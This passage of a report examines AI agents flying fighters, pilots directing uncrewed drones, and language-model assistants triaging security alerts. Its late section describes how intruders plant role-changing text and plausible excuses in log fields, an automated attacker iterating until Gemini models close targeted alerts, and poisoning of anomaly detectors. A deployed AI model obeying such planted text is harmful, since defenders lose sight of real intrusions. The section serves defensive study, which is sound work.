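| VENOM F-16s, from June 2026 | Control the aircraft in flight | Pilot monitors and can switch the agent off | Not published | Agent controlled the aircraft, no score |

The X-62A flights in April, under a project called *HAVE HEAT*, tested one difference between simulation and flight by sending the agent readings directly from an infrared sensor tracking a real T-38. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target, according to Lockheed, which makes the sensor. Using the real readings is harder because a passive infrared sensor measures a target's direction much better than its distance. An intercept here means that the agent steered into position. Ryan does not report how hard the T-38's crew tried to get away, and a target that holds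 its course is much easier to intercept than one that tries to evade.

VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model) mainly provides more test aircraft, since there is only one X-62A. The Air Force and DARPA added hardware and software to ordinary F-16s without changing the jets' core software. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the first one flew two years after the modifications began. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that pilots spent June checking that the aircraft worked, and an AI agent took control about a month later. A switch in the cockpit moves control between pilot and agent.

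DARPA will use these F-16s in its AI Reinforcements programme, which is meant to progress to several aircraft fighting beyond visual range and to prepare pilots to command uncrewed aircraft. At that range, pilots can detect opponents only with sensors, and much of the skill lies in deciding when to approach, fire or turn away. A supervising pilot may have more time to consider the agent's choices than in a dogfight, but can't check them by looking outside. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said in July that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether it can be trusted.

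Accounts differ on the three flights of Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. According to Saab's release, reproduced in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), the Gripen E gave control to Centaur, which manoeuvred the aircraft and then cued the pilot to fire. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) instead describes a pilot following the agent's commands, and places the first two flights in a simulator. Saab counts all three as flights of the aircraft, so the most likely explanation is that the first two were against a simulated opponent. Breaking Defense reports that the third was against a real Gripen D. If Saab's version is right, the pilot supervised Centaur's flying (on the loop) and kept the decision to fire (in the loop).

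Saab also changed the mission's conditions and withheld essential data from Centaur during the trials, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. These tests are useful because agents trained in simulation are most likely to fail when conditions change, but Saab has not published how much Centaur's performance suffered.

On 30 October 2026 Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the company's own agents were ready for operational deployment, and that the only delay was the time Sweden's air force and procurement agency needed to absorb them. He thought this could take "months, or single digits of years", which is too wide a range to commit Saab to much. Saab wants to sell the agents, and Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the company is still extending their abilities and flying them in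 more kinds of scenario. Flights in an operational type of fighter support a claim to about level 7, but the published evidence does not show that the agents have passed the tests needed for service.

### Does the pilot fight better?

An agent trained in simulation can fly a real fighter through a bounded task, such as intercepting a target. But no known published trial has tested whether a pilot who supervises an agent wins more fights, or survives more of them, than the same pilot flying by hand.

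An agent that flew better than the pilot might still be a poor partner if the pilot had to watch it closely or couldn't tell what it would do next. A pilot who has been looking at a display also needs time to take back control, because they must first work out where the aircraft is and what it is doing. In these trials, the crews knew in advance which task the agent would perform. In combat, they would also have to judge whether the agent could handle the situation, and the harm from a wrong judgement could outweigh the benefit of using the agent.

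A practical, direct test would have pilots fly the same kinds of mission with and without the agent, against opponents who can manoeuvre freely. The agent would sometimes receive bad sensor data. The test team would count simulated kills and losses, threats the pilot missed, and how quickly the pilot took over when the agent went wrong. The Army ran a simpler comparison for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in 1998, in a simulator with only four crews. The VENOM F-16s would suit a better one because the same pilot can fly the same jet with or without the agent by moving a switch. In July, DARPA described plans to test more agents and larger formations but did not mention such a comparison.

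## Directing uncrewed aircraft and choosing tactical options

A pilot gives an uncrewed wingman a task and leaves the flying to software on board, which may include an agent trained by reinforcement learning. When software flies the pilot's own jet, the pilot can feel a bad turn and take back the controls, but an uncrewed wingman may be miles away and has no stick within the pilot's reach.

The US Air Force is buying two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. The prototypes' designations begin with a Y. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), both companies received production contracts in June 2026, and the service wants more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and $150 million for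 advance purchases. A fighter pilot first directed one of the drones in flight about four months after the production contracts.

### One order, from the tablet to the drone

A test that GA-ASI (2026), General Atomics' aircraft business, announced in May shows most clearly how an order travels. It paired an F-35 on the ground with an MQ-20 Avenger in flight. The MQ-20 is an older General Atomics jet that has stood in for the new drones for more than five years.

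To move the drone farther north, for example, the F-35 pilot selects it on a cockpit tablet running Bashi, a control program from Autonodyne, and shifts one of its waypoints. The command travels through satellites in low orbit, so the two aircraft don't need a clear line of sight to each other. On the drone, General Atomics' autonomy software matches the command to one of its "skills", which are routines for jobs such as flying to a point. The software then works out the turn, speed and height and steers the aircraft.

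Finally, the drone reports back on its own actions and on other aircraft. In the test, it got the positions of those aircraft from ADS-B, the signal airliners use to broadcast where they are. This showed that the drone could send a track to the F-35, but not that it could find a hostile aircraft, which is harder because an enemy fighter would not broadcast its position.

The pilot in this example is in the loop for the task and at most on the loop for the flying. Human control over weapons is stricter, and Air Force Materiel Command stresses that people continue to oversee their release.

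The skills follow a government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which lets one company's software fly another company's aircraft. GA-ASI (2026) reported that software from Collins Aerospace flew General Atomics' FQ-42 this way in February 2026. The Air Force can then replace poor software without replacing the drone. But a familiar drone could behave differently after an update, and pilots would need to relearn what to expect from it.

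### When the link fails or the order is unclear

An enemy will try to jam the link between the pilot and the drone. If no acknowledgement arrives, the pilot can't tell whether the drone missed the order or carried it out and its reply got lost. Sending the order again might make the drone carry it out twice, for example by firing a second missile. Numbering each message prevents this, because the software can ignore any message whose number it has already seen.

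It is harder to decide what the drone should do while it is out of contact. It could finish its last task, circle and wait, or fly home. A drone that always finishes its task might strike a target after the pilot has tried to call off the attack. One that circles burns fuel, perhaps within range of enemy missiles. If drones always fly home, an enemy can get rid of them with a jammer. A sensible rule would depend on the task, so a drone might continue a patrol but abandon an attack. The Air Force has not published the rules its drones follow.

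More links make a complete loss of contact less likely. A US Navy project described by GA-ASI will use the MQ-20 with two military data links and the commercial Starlink satellites, so an enemy would have to block all three to cut contact. Designers still have to plan for losing contact, since a drone can also lose its antenna or its power.

Tablets make commands less ambiguous because the pilot picks from a fixed list, but it can still be unclear which object the pilot means. For example, a pilot might tap a hostile symbol and order an attack, and a moment later the sensors might reveal that the symbol was two aircraft flying close together. The drone could attack one, attack both or ask the pilot. Asking is the cautious choice, but it takes the pilot's attention and requires a working link. The display could also draw a line from the drone to its chosen target before the drone acts, so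 the pilot could spot a misunderstanding.

These are current concerns for the people preparing the drones for service. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit does much of that work. In *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, Trevithick and Altman (2026) quote the questions that the unit's director of operations, Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, had for December's exercise, one of which was "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

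### The flights of 2026

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone during a flight from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Lockheed Martin (2025) described the flight as a breakthrough for single-seat jets. The MQ-20 was a stand-in for the drones the Air Force is buying, which were used in the 2026 demonstrations.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the orders | Drones and tasks | Live or simulated |
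|---|---|---|---|
| February (announced) | F-22 pilot in flight | One MQ-20: manoeuvres, new waypoints, a combat air patrol, engaging a threat | Both aircraft flew; the engagement was simulated |
| May (announced) | F-35 pilot on the ground | One MQ-20: manoeuvres, new waypoints, sending tracks | The drone flew and the link was real; the F-35 did not fly |
| Early October | F-22 pilot in flight | One FQ-44: manoeuvres and combat tasks | Both aircraft flew; the combat tasks were simulated |
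| 26 October | Possibly an operator on the ground | Two FQ-44s: formation flying and air combat tactics beyond visual range | Both drones flew; no account of a real opponent |
| December | Not announced | Two FQ-42s and two FQ-44s: a large exercise with crewed fighters | The drones have reached Florida; no results yet |

The manufacturer's release (GA-ASI, 2026) calls the February flight a "live engagement" between the two aircraft, while The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes the threat engagement as simulated. Neither account mentions a weapon, and both can be right if "live" means only that real aircraft were flying.

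*Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) places the F-35 test at Edwards Air Force Base. The test tried out the satellite link and the tablet, but it gives little evidence about workload because the jet was parked and the pilot did not have to fly it.

October's flight was the first in which a fighter pilot directed one of the new drones. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that crewed fighters had flown beside both types over the summer without controlling them. The Air Force described the F-22 pilot as a "quarterback" who gave general directions to a single FQ-44. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the drone's software interpreted and carried out these directions. The announcement omits how many orders the pilot gave, how many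 the drone carried out correctly, and how well the pilot flew while directing it.

The two FQ-44s flew together over the Nevada Test and Training Range using Shield AI's Hivemind software, according to the Greek article *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls it the first formation flight by these drones. An AI-generated summary attached to the Greek article adds that an operator on the ground gave general instructions, which is plausible but needs a better source. If the drones did coordinate with each other, a pilot might eventually give one order to a pair instead of ordering each drone separately.

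Both types have also fired a real missile, the FQ-44 in July and the FQ-42 in November. The targets existed only as data. Before the July shot, testers had checked in simulation that the aircraft obeyed the operator's commands, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The shots are good evidence that the drones can release a missile safely, but nobody has reported a test of whether a pilot in the middle of a fight would assign the right target.

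In December two drones of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida for an exercise called Emerald Flag. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026) calls the exercise the drones' largest evaluation so far. Bartlett expected it to be the first time the drones would join older and newer fighters in an attack on an opponent's air power, and the first live run through the complete chain of steps. He said it would be small and hoped such exercises would build trust in the drones.

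Drones like these have taken part in large exercises before. The MQ-20 joined one on 24 February, when it used an infrared sensor to estimate a target's distance without help from a second aircraft, according to GA-ASI (2026). Boeing's MQ-28, originally developed for Australia, took part in another in the Pacific. Emerald Flag should be a stronger test of teamwork with American fighters, but DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force promises only "limited details" afterwards.

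### How many drones one pilot can direct

In the three demonstrations with a fighter pilot in command, the pilot had one drone. A rough calculation shows why the number may not rise quickly. Researchers who study robots call the number that one person can handle the "fan-out". It depends on how long each robot can work without attention (N) and how long each interaction takes (I). Each robot then needs a share I/(N + I) of the person's time. If the person can spare a share *a* of their time for robots, the most they can handle is:

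*a* × (N + I) / I

Suppose a drone can work alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the pilot's attention to read its report, choose a task and check the reply. Each drone takes up a sixth of the pilot's time, so a person with nothing else to do could direct six. A fighter pilot who also has to fly, talk on the radio and watch for missiles might have only a quarter of their time free. The formula gives 1.5 for that pilot, who could therefore direct one drone but not two. These numbers are invented, but the testers could have measured real ones by timing the pilots during the flights.

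The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the drones need decisions one at a time. Four drones that meet the same enemy formation will all need a decision at once. At 20 seconds each, the last one waits a minute, during which two jets flying head-on could get about 18 miles closer.

Developers can raise the limit by making the drones more independent or the interactions shorter. Greater independence raises N because the pilot can go longer without checking each drone. But it can also raise I, which offsets some of the gain, because a pilot who hasn't looked at a drone for five minutes may need longer to understand what it is doing. Giving one order to a whole group also saves time, but the software must then decide which drone does what, and the pilot may have to check that choice before anyone fires.

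Shorter interactions depend on the interface. A tablet is quick to add to an existing jet. The F-22 flight in 2025 used one with a new onboard computer that runs software from outside the jet's original systems, according to The Aviationist. But with a tablet, the pilot has to look down and use a hand, possibly while turning hard. Voice commands would free the hand, but they would compete with several radio networks and bring back the ambiguity that fixed menus avoid.

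Lockheed's OJ Sanchez described the 2025 interface as "simple and intuitive". A year later, Lt. Gen. Cropsey said simplicity was something the Air Force still had to work out. Trevithick reports that Cropsey compared the goal to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use. The drones will add data from many more sensors, and Cropsey thinks choosing what to shoot based on that data must feel largely intuitive. His account is more believable than Lockheed's because he was admitting a problem in his own programme, while Lockheed was promoting its work.

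Simulator studies could settle much of this cheaply by adding drones until pilots start to miss threats or respond too late, but no known published study has done so for pilots directing these aircraft. The closest evidence comes from Brand and Schulte's simulator study of German helicopter crews, which did not test for the maximum number of drones they could manage. It does suggest that an associate could raise the limit by taking over some of the pilot's other work when the drones need attention.

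### Europe's approach

Airbus wants the Eurofighter to be able to command drones by 2029. *Airbus DS to fast track CUC-T for Eurofighter* (Jennings, 2026) describes the software at the centre of the plan, MARS (Multiplatform Autonomous Reconfigurable and Secure), which will run on both the fighter and the drone. Its AI component, MindShare, takes the place of a pilot in the drone.

The American standard lets competing companies supply software for the same drone. Airbus also describes MARS as open and able to run on different hardware, but it is developing the software for both the fighter and the drone itself. This should make it easier to ensure that both aircraft interpret an order in the same way. It would also make air forces more dependent on Airbus, and a mistake in MARS could affect both aircraft. Airbus has teamed up with the American company Kratos to fly MARS on Kratos's XQ-58A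 Valkyrie drone, which will test how well it works on an aircraft that Airbus did not design.

Airbus also plans to add a communications function to the Litening V, a targeting pod that hangs under the Eurofighter. An external pod is easier to change than the jet's built-in radios. Like the American tablets, the modified pod would let an air force add drone control without waiting for a full cockpit rebuild.

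BAE Systems is working in Britain on how pilots might control drones. In June 2026 one of its test pilots, Andrew Mallery-Blythe, demonstrated this to reporters in a Eurofighter simulator. Jennings (2026) reports in *BAE Systems concepting Eurofighter control of CCAs for LTE* that the simulator had a single large screen instead of the present three, and a helmet that displays information in front of the pilot's eyes. The helmet could let the pilot follow the drones without looking down at a tablet.

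A company test pilot's demonstration of his employer's concept can't replace a workload study. Judging by the public evidence, the Eurofighter work is well behind the American flights. One advantage of being early is that BAE can still change its design after squadron pilots have tried it.

### Tactical options for battle managers

Battle managers make some tactical choices for pilots. They work at consoles on the ground or in a large aircraft, follow the wider fight and decide which aircraft should deal with which threat. The US Air Force has run experiments with Canada and Britain that compared people working with and without AI recommendations. The participants were battle managers, not aircrew.

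A battle manager might see two bombers approaching and have five fighters available, some low on fuel and some with the wrong missiles. The software would propose combinations of fighter, target and route, and the battle manager would pick one or reject them all. With three possible routes, there are 30 ways to send a single fighter, which a computer can list almost instantly.

Speed and the number of options are therefore weak measures on their own. Most of the 30 options might be useless because the fighter would run out of fuel. A fair comparison must include the time the battle manager spends checking the list. Independent experts should judge how many of the options would work and record whether the best option was missing, because a person choosing from a list may stop thinking about options that are not on it.

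Air Force Materiel Command's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) calls the experiments groundbreaking and lists better decisions, greater efficiency and easier cooperation between allies as potential benefits. These are aims, and another air force would need figures showing they had been met before it could rely on them.

Even good results with battle managers would not show whether the same list would help pilots. A battle manager has a large screen, colleagues nearby and often a few minutes to think, while a pilot would have to read the list while flying. Pilots may benefit most directly from a better plan from the battle manager, which would not add another display to the cockpit.

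### ARCADE and the debriefing

After a mission, fighter pilots review it in detail to find out what went wrong and why, but they can't ask a drone to explain its actions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building an assistant called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine) to help with this. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, wants pilots to be able to ask questions of the drone's data as they would of another pilot in the debriefing.

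ARCADE uses the mission plan and recorded flight data to answer questions about how a mission went. For example, if a drone turned away from a target that its human leader expected it to attack, the leader could ask why. ARCADE could compare the order with the drone's position, fuel and sensor readings at that moment, and answer that the drone had reached its fuel limit. Groll says pilots could find such answers in the raw data themselves, but ARCADE would save time because a debriefing may involve dozens of questions.

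An explanation can fit the data and still be wrong. The drone in the example may have been low on fuel and also have lost sight of the target. If rules written by engineers controlled the turn, the software's log might record which rule applied. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning leaves no such record, so ARCADE would have to infer the reason. Engineers could check its answer by rerunning the drone's software in simulation with more fuel. If the drone still turned away, low fuel was not the cause.

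Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledges that ARCADE can invent answers and show bias, as public language models do. Commercial models also do not understand pilots' jargon well. He says the team has made progress on these problems, but the laboratory has not published an error rate. The laboratory has given a prototype to the Experimental Operations Unit for testing and hopes that the whole Air Force will eventually use ARCADE. The Navy project with the MQ-20 also covers mission planning and debriefing.

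Pilots in a debriefing can check an answer against the recording. If they don't, the harm from a wrong answer comes later. A pilot who accepts the fuel explanation will expect the drone to attack next time if its tanks are full, and may plan around that.

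## Finding and explaining threats in network data

ARCADE answers questions about the recording of a single mission. An assistant that helps defend a network must first find the events worth asking about among millions or even billions of daily records, nearly all of which are harmless.

Armed forces publish little about how their assistants work, so the clearest example is a civilian one. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, built with two universities. The assistant supports training exercises on a "cyber range", an isolated network where a red team attacks and a blue team defends. This range imitates a shipping port, including the systems that run its machinery.

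### One alert, from the log to the decision

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the red team sent a phishing email to office staff, took control of a computer and moved from there to an engineering workstation. An alert from such an attack passes through seven stages, and errors can occur at each one.

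| Stage | What happens | How an error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Computers and network devices send log records to a central system | A device that sends no logs is a blind spot |
| Anomaly detection | Rules or statistical models flag suspicious or unusual events | An intruder using ordinary administrators' tools looks normal, while harmless new software looks suspicious |
| Grouping | CyberAlly removes near-duplicates, compares each remaining alert with the 15 most similar past ones, and discards it if it looks benign | An attack that resembles routine activity disappears |
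| Plain-language query | The analyst asks a question and software turns it into a search | A search of the wrong machine or hour finds nothing, which looks reassuring |
| Summary | A language model describes the alert and related events | The model invents a connection or omits the vital record |
| Recommended response | The model suggests actions, including commands to type | A command that is safe on an office computer stops the port's machinery |
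| Analyst's decision | The analyst closes the alert, looks for more evidence or opens a ticket | The analyst accepts a wrong summary or rejects a correct one |

CyberAlly's language model uses two collections of linked facts, one about earlier exercises and one about current alerts and the blue team's open tickets. It can therefore flag when a strange login involves a computer that a colleague is already investigating.

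Early filtering errors are the hardest to correct because later stages never receive what the filters removed. One two-day exercise produced more than 60,000 alert messages. Kim and colleagues' counts add up to about 2,500 after background noise is removed, and to 210 after duplicates are removed as well.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured such losses in a simulated company with 200 staff and about 415,000 log events a day. Without the logs from running software, one detection method found 28% of the attacks instead of 72%. Some attacks crossed several systems and left only weak signs in each. Combining those signs across linked people, devices and accounts raised the share of these attacks found from 62% to 81%, with the same limit of ten false alarms a day.

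### The US Army's tools

The Army collects its logs in Gabriel Nimbus, a data platform that DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon* describes as the Army's main system for defensive cyber operations. The number of devices sending logs to it almost in real time has doubled in recent years, according to AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*. Cyber Protection Teams also add some of the data their field kits collect, Federal News Network reports.

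By June 2026 the U.S. Army had added NimbusAI, which automates steps of the analysis, and GuardianGPT, a chat interface. The Army says operators can now question the data in ordinary language and receive a briefing. Capt. Ryan Brown, who leads the platform's integration, says NimbusAI allows one analyst "to act as many". The Army has not published figures to support these claims, such as how often GuardianGPT turns a question into the right search. An analyst who asks about failed logins "last night" might get no results if the logs use Greenwich time and the software searches the wrong hours. Displaying the search next to the answer would help the analyst notice the error.

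*Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) reports that analysts used AI tools from GEMINI, a project of the Army's Cyber Protection Brigade, to find an enemy's hidden command traffic in DNS, the system that converts website names into numeric addresses. Computers make these lookups constantly, and firewalls generally allow them. Malware can hide a message in the name it looks up. The request travels to a server the attacker controls, and the reply can contain an instruction. Detection software can look for long, random-looking names or lookups at suspiciously regular intervals.

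Roman, who was the command's head of public affairs, writes that the analysis took minutes instead of days and that traditional methods would have missed the traffic. This discovery is better evidence than a promise that the tools will work. But some legitimate products, such as antivirus software, also look up long, odd names, and the Army has not disclosed how many harmless lookups the tools flagged.

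GEMINI is not Google's language model Gemini, which a Cyber Protection Team tried for planning in early 2026. Soldiers checked everything the model produced, according to *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026), which does not report whether the model still saved time once the checking was counted.

### What the 87% leaves out

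Army Cyber Command has published a success rate for one tool, Panoptic Junction. Roman reports that the prototype detected malicious activity with 87% success.

Booz Allen Hamilton built the tool from off-the-shelf AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order*. It uses the Pentagon's security records for each computer system and intelligence about current threats to work out which risks matter most for that system. A second set of AI functions then searches the event logs for those risks. One of the two main test scenarios imitated Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that avoids malware and misuses legitimate tools already on the network.

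The Army has not published how many attacks the tests included, how the tool did in each scenario, or what counted as a success. If an attack left fifty suspicious events and the tool caught one of them, its detection rate would be 100% counted by attack but only 2% counted by event.

According to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, who then led the command, said the missed detections were all either failed attacks or behaviour that "could be categorized as benign". Defenders still want to know about failed attacks because the attacker may try again. And if some of the "malicious" test events were really benign, the testers may also have mislabelled some of the events counted as successful detections.

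The most important missing figure is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a network produces one million events, of which 100 are malicious. A tool detects 87% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- True alerts: 0.87 × 100 = 87
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are real: 87 / (87 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Analysts would need more than 2,500 hours to review these alerts at 15 minutes each. Catching all 100 malicious events would hardly help, because 99% of the alerts would still be false. At a detection rate of 87%, half the alerts would be real only if the tool flagged about one harmless event in 11,500. The detection rate is therefore not enough to judge a tool without knowing how often it flags harmless events.

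The 1% false alarm rate is an assumption, but it is plausible: simple detection rules in Canale's simulated company raised about 1.1 false alarms for every 100 events, or 4,640 a day. Those rules found 73% of the attacks. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found only 1% of the attacks.

Barrett said one aim of the 12-month pilot that followed the prototype was to reduce false positives. The Army was still running a pilot in July 2025 and has not published its results.

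### Letting a language model sort the alerts

A language model could remove many false alerts before an analyst sees them, but it is too slow to read every event. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing systems take three to five seconds per alert. Working one at a time at three seconds each, a model would need almost 35 days for a million events, but about eight hours for the 10,086 alerts in the example.

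Models also close real alerts, which is a greater problem. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also left analysts with no alert about 31% to 44% of the attacks. At the same rates, the example above would leave about 1,000 false alerts and between 49 and 60 true ones. Roughly one alert in twenty would then be real, but analysts would miss 27 to 38 more attacks.

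In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (SOC stands for security operations centre), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave a language model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. For each one, the model received only the alert itself and had to search the logs for everything else. They tried five common ways of organising its reasoning, and the model missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on the method.

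The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With four of the five approaches, it dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which its searches for surrounding activity found no records. Asking it to review its own work made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal, and a fourth decides between them and can send the others back for more evidence. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its published scores imply that only about 12 of the alerts it passed on were false alarms.

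This is a big improvement, but the test was narrow. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Without any AI, escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known that beforehand, but it means AIDA's score comes mostly from recognising one attacker's scans of a website.

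Models do well when someone else has already selected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of the alerts in one set and 97% in another, although the second set had only five real attacks and GPT-5 missed one of them. Tsegai and colleagues point out that this benchmark supplies the relevant network recording with each alert. Half the alerts in the first, larger set were real, so the 98% score is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would perform on a queue in which one alert in a hundred is real.

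Canale limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with the highest risk scores went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. As a result, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and wrongly dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision. In three new simulations, it wrongly dismissed four of 23.

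The complete system still found only 61% of all attacks in the original simulations and 57% in the new ones. It found 17% of attacks of types that its rules had not been tuned to catch.

### Analysts working with an assistant

These tests left out the analyst, who might catch the model's mistakes or repeat them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared professional analysts with and without a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails. Mohsin and colleagues report results from CyberAlly's exercises. For comparison, the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes an earlier trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot.

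| Study | People and task | Speed | Errors | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono, 2025 | 167 analysts, 25 reported emails each | 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | 88% of malicious emails found, compared with 79% without the agent | Yes, 52 analysts |
| Mohsin and colleagues, 2025 | 10 defenders in each exercise, attacks on a simulated port | Investigations down from 3 hours to 1, response from 8 hours to 90 minutes | False positives down from 70% to 35% | None described |
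| Security Copilot trial, 2023 | 149 novices, security tasks | 26% faster | 7% more accurate | Yes |

Microsoft tested its own products in both controlled trials. Bono's 6.5-times gain depends on analysts never opening the emails the agent marks as safe, and the agent made no mistakes on the original emails. Bono also calculated a harder case, in which a fifth of the emails are malicious, the agent finds 80% of them, and 80% of its warnings are correct. The gain then falls to 3.1 times. With an agent of that accuracy, analyst and agent together would find 70% of the malicious emails, fewer than the control group's 79%, though the difference could be due to chance.

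Most of the gain came from reading fewer emails, since analysts who worked through the whole queue with the agent's advice took about as long per email as the control group. When Bono changed the agent's verdict on malicious emails to "safe", these analysts missed 46% of them, compared with 17% in the control group.

The CyberAlly figures are larger but much weaker evidence. Mohsin and colleagues do not explain where the "before" figures come from. Blue teams improve with practice, and the attacks differed between exercises, so some of the improvement might have happened without the assistant. The developers had also trained CyberAlly on data from five exercises on this range, and it would have far less information about an unfamiliar network. The assistant sometimes wrongly blocked connections, and analysts had to reverse the blocks. *DEFENGRAPH* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2026), the developers'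 follow-up, aims to make the assistant better at tracking the order of events, which language models often get wrong.

Analysts may use assistants differently in daily work. The same survey describes a 2025 study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who put 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common purpose was understanding a command (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%). In 41% of cases the analyst asked one question and didn't follow up. These analysts seem to have used the model mainly to look things up.

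### From civilian centres to military networks

Bono's results should carry over fairly well to the military, because its staff receive phishing emails too. The port exercises are also relevant, since armed forces depend on ports and airfields. Hull's Cyber Protection Team practised defending systems for aviation, logistics and medical care.

The evidence applies less well when such a team hunts on another organisation's network, where it may have few logs and no record of what is normal. Canale's test on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory comes closest to this. The records contained a known mock attack but came from a single source, with nothing to link accounts to people or devices. The software flagged unusual logins 32,000 times a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, it found signs of the attackers only once.

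Military defenders also face state-backed intruders, who are rarer than criminals and more likely to use new methods. Their rarity worsens the base-rate problem, and new methods bring the detection rate closer to Canale's 17% than to the 61%.

Armed forces may not use the same models either. Army Cyber Command has deliberately avoided the leading commercial models for its new agents, partly because of their cost, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. This difference may matter less than expected, because AIDA performed almost as well with a small open-weight model. Tsegai and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B and 0.958 with their main model. How the assistant gathers and checks evidence may therefore matter more than the size of the model.

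### How an attacker could mislead the assistant

Attackers write part of the evidence that an assistant reads. The log of a failed login can include the username the intruder typed, and other logs record file names, commands and browser identification strings. An intruder can put text meant for the language model in these fields.

Crude orders to ignore the evidence no longer seem to work on models. They failed in the experiments in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), though text that gave the model a different role was more effective. The model's summaries were much easier to corrupt than its decisions about whether an alert was malicious. This is a concern because a busy analyst may read the summary without opening the log.

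Canale also found that planted instructions rarely worked, but plausible excuses did, such as a note that an engineer had authorised a suspicious program for an urgent repair. An automated attacker saw the model's verdict after each attempt and rewrote its excuse. Excluding cases the models closed without any excuse, the attacker got a small Gemini model to close 56% of the cases it targeted within eight attempts, and the stronger Gemini 4 to close 17% within four. Real intruders seldom see the verdict, so they would learn more slowly, although they could guess it from whether the defenders react.

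Poisoned data works more gradually. Anomaly detectors learn what is normal from past activity, so if an intruder is already inside when the learning begins, the detector can learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal. Similarly, CyberAlly adds analysts' decisions to its stored knowledge, so one wrongly closed alert could become a reason to close the next. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress that AI models are vulnerable throughout their supply chains, starting with the training data, and called for several layers of protection.

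Software can check a suspicious activity's stated excuse against a record that the intruder can't edit. If a log entry mentions an urgent repair, the software can look for that repair in the maintenance system. This is more useful than telling the model to treat log entries only as data, because the model can still believe a false excuse that it reads as data. Showing the original entry beside the summary also gives the analyst a chance to spot planted text. To guard against poisoned training data, defenders can record where the data came from, have people review it, and compare the updated detector with an older version.

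Limits on the model's authority help here too. Canale's attacker tried to hide seven attacks for which the complete system relied on Gemini 4's verdict. It got the model to close the targeted alert in two cases, but each attack had also set off another alert that the attacker could not influence, so analysts were still notified of all seven. Seven cases are too few to establish how safe the design is.

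A misled assistant can do more damage if it can change the network itself, as the Army intends for the agents in its Project Griffin. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," an Army official said in August, quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026).

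## Carrying out cyber tasks with AI agents

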